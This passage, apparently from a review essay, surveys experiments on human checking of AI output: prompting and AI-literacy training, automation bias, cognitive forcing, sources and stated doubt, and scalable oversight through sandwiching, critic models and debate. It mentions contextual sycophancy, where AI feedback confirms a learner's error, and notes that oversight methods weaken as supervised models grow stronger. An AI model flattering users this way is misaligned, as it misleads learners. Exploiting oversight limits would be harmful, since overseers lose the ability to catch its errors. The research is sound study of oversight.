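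The value of expertise depends on how much harm a missed error does. A marketing specialist whose article is slightly worse than an analyst's loses very little. But if a payroll script is wrong one month in twelve, catching the few extra defects that an expert would notice could matter more than all the time the AI saved. Specialists could test this by inspecting a sample of finished work from users at each level of expertise, without knowing who produced it.

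## What training improves prompting and checking?

Schools and employers probably like courses on using AI because they can fit into an afternoon, while a working knowledge of a subject usually takes months or years to acquire. Most of the training researchers have tested teaches people to prompt, and some teaches them how AI systems fail and how to question their outputs. The results vary a lot, and longer courses have not clearly done better than short ones.

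### Prompting techniques

In *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering*, Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 29 science journalists in Switzerland a two-hour workshop on standard prompting techniques, such as including examples, asking the model to reason in steps and refining a prompt over several rounds. Before and after the workshop, each journalist used ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) to turn the summary of a medical article into a social media post of up to 280 characters. One article was about whether psychiatric hospital care reduces later suicidal behaviour, and the other about gun violence and suicidal thoughts among Black adults in the US.

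The journalists rated their own expertise with ChatGPT slightly higher after the workshop (3.72 out of 7, up from 3.38). They rated its help with the task slightly lower (4.76, down from 4.93), though that change could easily be due to chance. Some complained that its writing read like a "secondary school dissertation". Of the 29 journalists, 21 refined their prompts over several rounds, up from 16 before the workshop.

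Four academics then scored the posts without knowing which were written before the training. A post lost a point for each factual error or misleading statement and gained a point for each useful detail, such as a limitation of the research. After the training, the average score rose for posts about the psychiatric article and fell for posts about the gun violence article. Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that the training may suit some topics better than others.

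A simpler explanation is that each comparison is between two different halves of the class, because nobody wrote about the same article twice. The table rearranges the scores to show this.

| Journalists | Psychiatric article | Gun violence article |
|---|---|---|
| Started with the psychiatric article | −1.31 (before training) | −0.62 (after training) |
| Started with the gun violence article | −0.69 (after training) | 0.13 (before training) |

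The journalists in the bottom row did better on both articles, by 0.62 points when they had the training and by 0.75 points when they didn't. One would expect this if they happened to be a little better at the task and the workshop made no difference. Averaging the two comparisons gives a training effect of almost zero, although with so few people the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. Bashardoust and colleagues call the changes in these scores non-significant in their text but mark them as significant in their table.

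Another 285 people, rating the posts as ordinary readers, saw little difference between those from before and after the workshop. The study also had no untrained group, so the journalists' greater confidence may have come from an afternoon of practice rather than from the teaching.

### Practice in stating requirements

Lessons on technique don't help much if the user leaves out facts that only they can supply. Ma, Shen and colleagues therefore designed the training in *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (2024) to omit technique and focus on requirements, which are the conditions the output has to meet.

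The researchers randomly divided 30 novices into two groups of 15. Before and after the training, everyone tried to copy two programs, a game such as Connect 4 and a chatbot such as a travel adviser. Participants could play the game and read some of the chatbot's conversations. They had to work out each program's rules and write a prompt that would reproduce it. Their score was the average of the percentage of rules that the prompt stated correctly and the percentage of features that appeared when GPT-4o followed the prompt.

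The training took 40 minutes. One group watched a 20-minute video of prompting advice and then practised with ChatGPT on two other programs, a version of Tetris and an email proofreader. The other group worked on the same two programs with a tutor chatbot, which compared what they wrote with an expert's list of requirements and gave feedback on the most serious mistake:

- If a learner mixed up the rows and columns of the Tetris board, the tutor told them to check the dimensions.
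- If they forgot the title above the board, it asked what was at the top.
- If they wrote only that keys should move the pieces, it could show them a game in which the pieces moved upwards, because nothing they had written ruled that out.

The group with the tutor improved from 21.9% to 40.9%. The group with the video started at 24.8% and gained 0.7 points. After using the tutor, people left out fewer requirements (3.2 each, down from 5.6) but stated slightly more of them wrongly (0.7, up from 0.5).

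At the end, participants could run their chatbot prompt and revise it. Eight of the 15 people trained on requirements changed a requirement, and for five of those eight the changes fully worked. In the video group, only two people changed a requirement, while eight changed the wording or grammar and five changed nothing. The programming students who got stuck rewording their prompts had much the same problem as the video group.

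Ma and colleagues also tested whether software could do this work for the user. When a popular tool automatically rewrote everyone's prompts, the group with the tutor still did better. They also ran the prompts on o3-mini, a newer model. The correlation between requirement quality and output quality rose from 0.71 to 0.80, so the better model did not make a list of requirements less useful.

The gain is large for 40 minutes of training, but there are reasons to expect a smaller one in ordinary work. Participants took the test straight after the training. The model's output improved by only 12.7 points, half as much as the requirements did. Participants were also copying something that already existed, whereas a bakery owner who wants a sales forecast has no finished version to look at.

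It is also unclear which part of the training worked, because one group both practised stating requirements and got reliable feedback, while the other had neither. Ma and colleagues suspect that the feedback was crucial, because a novice's first prompt is often so incomplete that the model's reply gives little idea of what to fix. The training worked even though about 11% of the tutor's responses in a sample were wrong. But the tutor had a list of the right answers, and someone would have to write one for each new exercise.

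### Better prompting and worse answers

Training that makes an AI system easier to use could also make people rely on it more when it is wrong. The best evidence for this is a 2023 experiment with 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants, described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and videos and documents on how to prompt it effectively.

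About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe in 18 short tasks, which GPT-4 handled well. The others used a spreadsheet and interviews with company insiders to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers had made sure that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone just pasted in the material.

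| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average quality (out of 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Brand task: chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand task: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand task: how coherent the argument was (out of 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

The overview slightly improved consultants' work on tasks that GPT-4 was good at. But on the brand task, consultants who received it were correct about 11 percentage points less often than those who had GPT-4 alone. This result is not conclusive, because it comes from a single task and a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time if the overview had no effect. The consultants who received the overview also finished about five minutes sooner, which is harder to attribute to chance. The experiment didn't test why, but the overview may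 have made them more confident in the tool, or just quicker at getting a complete answer from it.

Managers who receive such recommendations can also be misled by how well they are argued. Graders who did not know the right answer found the arguments written with AI more coherent, even when the recommendation was wrong. A current model might well take the interviews into account, so it would probably get this particular task right. The trade-off would remain for any task that a model gets wrong when the user expects it to succeed.

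### Learning the subject

The evidence that training in the subject itself helps is limited, because nearly all of it compares people who already have the knowledge with people who don't. In the brand task, consultants who had been at the firm for a year or less were right about 12 percentage points less often than their colleagues, after adjusting for their performance on a similar earlier task. That figure combines people who used AI with those who didn't, so it shows the value of experience in general, not specifically for catching an AI's mistakes.

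A single course seems to help with some tasks. Students who had taken one programming course solved nearly twice as many of the small Python tasks as those who had never programmed. But resisting wrong advice may take much more than one course. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists read mammograms with a supposed AI system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, those with moderate experience rated 24.8% of the mammograms correctly when the AI was wrong, only five percentage points more than the inexperienced readers and about 21 points fewer than the very experienced ones.

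So the moderately experienced radiologists, presumably competent by most standards, were barely better protected than the beginners. This fits badly with the idea that competence brings most of the benefit of expertise. The result and the idea could both be true if competence is enough to get good work out of an AI system that is usually right, but recognising when it is wrong takes longer to learn.

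None of these studies assigned subject training at random, and people who stay in a profession for many years may differ from those who leave. Many of the people who built a model to predict departures would have needed to know only that the columns used to define the label must not also be used to predict it. In a small trial, researchers could spend ten minutes teaching this to a randomly chosen half of a group of novices, then test whether that half was more likely to catch this error in an AI's notebook. Short lessons like this might prevent the most damaging errors in a particular kind of work.

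### Learning that AI makes mistakes

Another approach is to teach people how AI systems go wrong, in the hope that they will check outputs more carefully. Longer courses often include this. The 44 physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

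Physicians who got the error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who got the flawed ones scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after adjustment. If the errors only affected the three cases that contained them, physicians lost about 28 points on each. The effect on people who read the advice may be larger, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

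The trial shows that physicians still had a serious weakness after 20 hours of training. It doesn't show that the course failed, because every participant had taken it and untrained physicians might have done even worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, since all its participants had received training in AI. Those with access to a model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, but the model alone did 11.5 points better than the physicians who used it. In a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, accuracy cues displayed with the recommendations raised scores by 7.6 points, so trained doctors evidently still had room to improve.

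In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned high school seniors either to an untrained group or to read a text explaining how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Across both groups, students accepted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and the text did not significantly reduce this. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the trial, students who had read the text rejected more of the correct advice.

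A warning like this can make people more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Whether that helps depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a lesson makes people reject wrong answers 10 percentage points more often and right answers 5 points more often. Suppose also that someone who rejects a wrong answer always finds the right one, and someone who rejects a right answer always ends up wrong.

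- If the AI is wrong on 50 of 100 questions, the lesson brings 5 extra corrections and 2.5 new mistakes.
- If the AI is wrong on 10 of 100 questions, it brings 1 extra correction and 4.5 new mistakes.

The same lesson would therefore appear to work in an experiment with many planted errors but do harm in everyday use. It is also optimistic to assume that people always find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one, especially if they are not experts.

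### Learning where AI makes mistakes

More specific warnings ought to avoid some of this. Instead of saying that the AI is sometimes wrong, a lesson could say that it is bad at, for example, percentages. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, examined when such a lesson is worth teaching. They use two measures for a group of similar questions:

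- Coverage = the AI's errors in the group ÷ all of its errors
- Error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

For instance, if an AI makes 40 errors and gets 12 questions about percentages wrong and 18 right, coverage is 12/40, or 30%, and the error ratio is 12/18, or 0.67. High coverage means the warning would apply to many of the AI's errors, and a high error ratio means it would not put people off too many correct answers. Stringham and colleagues chose a minimum error ratio of 0.5, which is one wrong answer in three.

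On a set of 4,900 school maths problems, five kinds of problem met that standard for GPT-3.5 and together contained 37.6% of its errors. Only one kind met it for GPT-4o, a stronger model, and it contained 11.2% of that model's errors. Warning GPT-4o users about that one kind would give them less to remember, but would miss nearly nine in ten errors. If this is typical, lists of known weaknesses become less useful as models improve, and people need a new list for each model.

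Such lessons have had mixed results. An earlier attempt by Mozannar and colleagues improved people's accuracy when an AI helped them classify images, but not when a language model helped them answer exam questions. Stringham and colleagues suspected that accuracy was the wrong thing to measure, so they also measured how well people predicted whether the model would get a question right. Teaching improved these predictions but not the accuracy of people and model together.

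That odd kind of success makes sense because someone may learn that the AI is unreliable at algebra and still be unable to do the algebra. Knowing this then helps only if they can ask someone else or leave the question unanswered, which most jobs allow but most experiments don't.

### Practice in questioning an answer

The most encouraging classroom result comes from *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school a two-hour workshop, which explained how language models produce text and why they make mistakes. Pupils also practised in small groups. Each group got a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer, and then revised the prompt or asked another question.

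Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The pupils were not told that half of these prompts left out important information.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
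| Final score (out of 20) | 10.29 | 11.38 |

Pupils from the workshop rejected more of the incomplete prompts but not significantly more of the complete ones. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. They seem to have been more discerning rather than just more suspicious. The evidence isn't firm, though, because their ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, measured by d′, was 0.53 compared with 0.28 for the other pupils, and the difference could be due to chance.

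What pupils did after noticing a problem may have mattered more than noticing it. When pupils without the workshop replaced a complete prompt with their own, they scored about four points lower on average than when they accepted one, probably because they left out something important. Workshop pupils showed no such drop. Among pupils who accepted an incomplete prompt, those who asked follow-up questions tended to give better final answers only if they had attended the workshop.

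The school assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, so the two groups may have differed in how much science they knew. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The two groups' final scores were only about one point apart, and both were not much more than half marks.

The workshop did not teach pupils to check facts against other sources, either. Asking the same chatbot again is a weaker check, because the user's own mistake may have influenced its answer. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) describes how a learner's first mistake can shape the AI's feedback, which then confirms the mistake. A follow-up question that repeats the mistake, such as "So the heavier ball lands first, right?", is therefore unlikely to help.

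### Practice with feedback on missed errors

Looking for planted errors and then learning which were missed is closer to the skill people need. The programmers in the coding experiment fixed 51.4% of silent defects after seeing their results, up from 27.8%, though practice may explain part of that gain. Watching an expert work doesn't show people what they would have overlooked themselves, and the students who watched a demonstration of data cleaning still missed most of their chances to have the AI explain or criticise something.

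A proper trial would give two groups the same AI outputs to check and tell only one group which errors it had missed. Most of the outputs should be correct, as they are in ordinary use, and the researchers should count false alarms as well as errors found. They should also test people again after a month or more. Among the training experiments with an untrained or differently trained group, one of the longest gaps before the test was two days, in the study by Clerc and colleagues.

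### Training as a legal duty

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to do what they can to give their staff a sufficient level of AI literacy, taking account of what staff already know and what they use the systems for. This duty took effect in February 2025.

The Act has stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring. Organisations that use these systems must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Each system must also be designed so that these people can stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed softening the general literacy duty and delaying the high-risk rules, so anyone who has to comply should check the current wording and dates.

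It is reasonable to require basic training, because people who don't know that a chatbot invents sources have little reason to look them up. But the evidence doesn't support treating a completed course as proof that someone can oversee an AI system. The physicians had 20 hours of training as well as medical degrees, and wrong advice still lowered their scores considerably. The students who read about ChatGPT's limits were aware of over-reliance but still relied on ChatGPT too much.

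Asking staff how competent they feel would not reliably show how well they prompt or check either. In the French school, pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI were almost uncorrelated with their scores (0.01), and the journalists felt more expert without clearly writing better posts. An employer would learn more by planting errors in three or four of 20 outputs from its staff's actual work, then counting how many errors each person finds and how many correct outputs they reject.

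## Which changes to the tools help people check?

Software can interrupt people just as they are about to accept an answer, whereas training has to change what they do weeks later. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites studies of medical diagnosis in which prompts at the moment of decision improved doctors' accuracy more than teaching them about common errors of thinking. Other designs change what appears beside the answer or use a second AI model to look for faults.

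### Making people think before they accept

Such prompts are called cognitive forcing. In medicine they include checklists and a compulsory pause before a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea on AI advice with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrate.

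In the ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion appeared straight away, with figures for carbohydrate and flavour to justify it. Three forcing designs held it back:

- **On demand:** people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- **Update:** people answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

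| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on the same meals. Across all the meals, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. The three forcing designs did about equally well, even though one only made people wait.

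People found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones. People who liked and trusted the system most also tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a company that chose a design by customer ratings could easily choose the wrong one. Forcing helped most people find the right ingredient. But when the AI was wrong, forcing significantly improved the full decision, including the choice of substitute, only for people who enjoy effortful thinking (from 2% to 11%).

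Nearly half of the participants, who were not nutritionists, could find the right ingredient without help. Forcing seems to have made them use what they already knew, and there is no reason to expect it to give them new knowledge.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried forcing on the plans that an AI system writes before it does a job. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews, each with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving their final verdict, participants in three of the four groups had to answer questions about the plan:

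- **Assumptions:** they chose a step and said what the AI must have assumed, either by picking from a short list or in their own words.
- **What-if:** they chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- **Both:** they answered the assumptions question and then the what-if questions.

The fourth group just clicked "Proceed".

People accepted faulty work least often after the assumptions question and most often after the what-if questions. That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". The choice of question therefore seems to matter, but the experiment did not show that asking one is better than asking none.

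A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, reversed two of the raw results. It ranked the four groups in exactly the opposite order for accuracy, and it found that people judged faulty work more accurately than sound work. Both reversals would make sense if the second analysis had accidentally counted wrong judgements as right ones. If so, its results would strengthen the evidence for the assumptions question, but as published the two analyses conflict.

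The questions did not significantly increase the overall mental effort that people reported. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred the assumptions question and four preferred the what-if questions, though one person said the what-if questions "interrupted my thought process". Another person had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking. When asked about assumptions, they went back to one step and noticed that the AI had assumed it had information that was not in the task.

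A novice can probably answer the assumptions question, because a language model wrote the options and the user only has to recognise a plausible one. But the list may omit the assumption that matters. In the plan for predicting which employees will leave, a model might well list "long hours lead people to resign" but leave out the use of the same columns for the label and the features.

### Explanations, sources and expressions of doubt

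An explanation might help people check an answer by giving them something to examine. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each participant answered eight obscure factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources.

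| What Theta gave | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People often accepted the wrong answers in the first row because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

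An explanation is most likely to raise acceptance of a wrong answer when it is consistent and the reader doesn't know enough to dispute it. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, so readers could find the error with simple arithmetic. People gave the right answer 30.3% of the time when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, and 16.7% of the time when it didn't. As models get better at writing consistent explanations, as Wen and colleagues' model did, users will have fewer contradictions to notice.

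Sources have a different weakness: 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened at least one source and 24.2% of the time if they opened none. Answers took about twice as long when people opened a source (2.1 minutes against 1.1). People chose when to click, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true in ordinary use.

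People caught errors best with sources alone. But by the rates in the table, they would get more answers right overall with both sources and an explanation if the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. If it was right 90% of the time, they would get 74% right with both and 69% with sources alone. The explanation would help because people would trust the AI more, not because they would check it better.

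A tool can also indicate how likely its answers are to be right. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". Such phrases can therefore strongly affect whether people rely on an answer, but they help only if the less certain phrases appear when the model is more likely to be wrong.

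A 2024 experiment tested whether people answer more accurately when an AI search tool expresses doubt. The 404 participants answered difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could also search the web. Half of the tool's answers were wrong. People who saw answers with no expression of doubt got 63.9% of the questions right, compared with 72.8% for people who saw half of the answers begin with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Impersonal phrases such as "There is uncertainty, but" had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

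The doubts the tool expressed in that experiment were unrelated to whether an answer was right, so they could not have pointed people to the errors. They may have worked by making people more careful in general. But a group without the AI tool got 74.2% right and took less time per question, so the expressed doubts did no more than undo most of the harm from a bad tool.

### Testing help for people who can't judge the answer

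If a checker lacks subject knowledge, another AI system might supply it. To find out whether that works, researchers need to know the right answers when the checker doesn't. Cotra proposed a test for this in 2021, called sandwiching because the AI's ability lies between that of two groups of people:

1. Researchers choose a task on which the AI does better than typical non-experts but worse than experts.
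2. Non-experts use the AI in any way they like to get the best answers they can. They get no help from experts, and can't read anything that experts have written on the subject.
3. Experts then score the results.

The non-experts also need good reason to be confident in their answers, because in later use no experts would be there to correct them. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get reliable medical advice from a language model trained on both good research and nonsense.

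Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version at Anthropic, using existing answer keys instead of the experts. One group of five people answered 100 specialised exam questions. Another group answered 100 questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. Both groups could question an AI assistant they knew was unreliable.

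People using the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did without it. These results exclude one person from each group who, unaided, did far better than the others and better than the model. Excluding them makes sense because they weren't really non-experts at these tasks, but it leaves only four people per task.

Researchers still measure how close non-experts come to the result that experts would get from the same AI system. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies this test to people who describe the software they want in ordinary language and leave an AI system to build it.

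### Critiques by a second model

A second AI model can give more structured help by examining the first one's output and reporting any faults. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed test of which parts of such a report are useful. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, took 1,918 sentences that the company's Gemini model had written for users and asked people recruited online to judge whether each was accurate. They had not selected these people for skill in fact-checking.

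A second model checked the same sentences. It split each one into claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for an individual person. Its confidence was fairly well calibrated, and it was right only 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. People did better on those sentences, so the researchers used them to test nine kinds of assistance, with about 70 people in each group.

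Showing people the search results and quotations, without the model's reasoning or verdict, was the only change that significantly improved their accuracy, which rose by four points to 73.3%. The evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the hidden verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong (64.0% with the evidence, 61.5% without).

The full report, with reasoning and verdict, was more persuasive. It raised people's accuracy to around 85% when the verdict was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided people when the verdict was wrong. Overall, it did not reliably improve their accuracy, even though the tool displayed warnings in several places that it could mislead them.

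The benefit of the evidence also disappeared with practice. In a later round with people from the same pool, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% over the full set. The evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the full report with its confidence level made people less accurate. A tool that helps beginners may therefore need to show less as they improve.

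Other results are also mixed. According to Jain and colleagues, a critic model called CriticGPT beat individual people at finding faults, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small trial in which four reviewers read the same AI critique of a research paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original conference reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have settled some genuine disagreements, or it may have pulled the reviewers towards the same view, in which case asking more reviewers would add little.

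Better displays might help people find faults without being told where to look. *ExCritique* (2026) presents many AI-written explanations visually, and people using it found more problematic explanations than people using a simpler tool. But it is for researchers and practitioners, and it is unknown how much it would help novices.

### Debate between two models

A person who reads a single critique still has to decide whether to believe it. In a debate, two models defend opposing answers and the person picks a winner. Researchers hope each model will point out faults in the other's case that a non-expert would not find alone.

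In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analysed judgements by 507 people about little-known developments in science and technology. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported early research. Participants chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison condition, participants could question a single adviser, which argued for one answer and was wrong half the time.

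The debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With the single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The single-adviser result is worrying because ordinary chatbots also usually present one side.

The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. People chose between two answers, so ignoring the debate and tossing a coin would also have raised their accuracy from 41% to about 50%. The final scores in the two conditions differed by only nine points, which could easily be due to chance with roughly 100 people in each.

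More encouragingly, people's confidence after a debate was informative. They were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 75.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, though only 27.6% of ratings were that high. Combining several people's independent votes also helped, with accuracy rising from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Group discussion after the debate brought no further improvement.

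Carro and colleagues also review earlier experiments, which help to explain when debate works:

- It helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, and so knew something the judge didn't.
- Without such an advantage, it did not consistently beat simply asking the judge the question.
- In a 2026 study, it helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

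The fact-checking experiment fits this pattern. Jain and colleagues showed some people two opposing reports on each sentence, which amounts to a debate with one turn per side. The reports neither helped nor harmed them. The model was less accurate on those sentences than the people were, and they could search the web themselves, so the reports could add little.

AI models can judge debates in place of people, but it isn't safe to assume this will work with every model. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who read debates about COVID-19 judged 70.1% of the claims correctly, while AI judges imitating people with various backgrounds and beliefs judged 78.5% correctly. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, however, debate improved the judgements of some AI models and not others. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from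 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance.

### If errors become rarer and harder to see

Cognitive forcing and expressions of doubt mainly require attention. Checking sources also takes time, and enough knowledge to tell whether a page supports a claim. A debate can work for people who know little about the subject, since they only have to compare two arguments, but they may have to read 600 words to settle a single question.

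Like lessons that warn people about AI's mistakes, designs that make them more suspicious of every answer can do more harm than good when errors are rare. In the experiment with meals, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and apparently lowered it by about five when the AI was right. On those figures, forcing raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by nearly four points. It could still be worthwhile if missed errors do enough harm.

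Sending people only the cases the model is least sure about works better when errors are rare. In the fact-checking experiment, the model was wrong on 12% of all the sentences but on about 40% of those it was least sure about. People who check only these sentences see errors more often, which should make it easier to stay alert. When people judged these sentences using the quotations as evidence, and the researchers took the majority view, accuracy over the whole set rose from 87.7% to 91.3%.

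This approach misses errors the model makes with high confidence. About 125 of its roughly 236 wrong verdicts were on sentences that never reached a person, so improving the reviewers' screens could not have caught them. Someone would also have to check a random sample of the confident verdicts, at least to estimate how many are wrong.

Paying more attention does little to help people find errors that are hard to see. Most of the novices who built a model to predict departures would probably have missed the leak even if the software had made them wait 30 seconds. But if a critic or an opposing debater had pointed it out, they could have confirmed it by comparing two lists of columns. The most promising feature of critiques and debates for non-experts is that a good one can turn a problem that requires expertise into a check they can do themselves.

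This only works if the second model finds the fault, and it may have the same blind spots as the first. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models were better critics, but their outputs were also harder to criticise. It also summarises *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which compared four ways for weaker AI systems to oversee stronger ones. Debate succeeded most often for a given difference in strength, but all four methods worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

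That comparison assumed that both debaters would argue in earnest. Carro and colleagues went further and always gave one debater the correct answer to defend. Outside an experiment, both answers might be wrong, but a non-expert who can only compare the arguments would still choose one of the answers.
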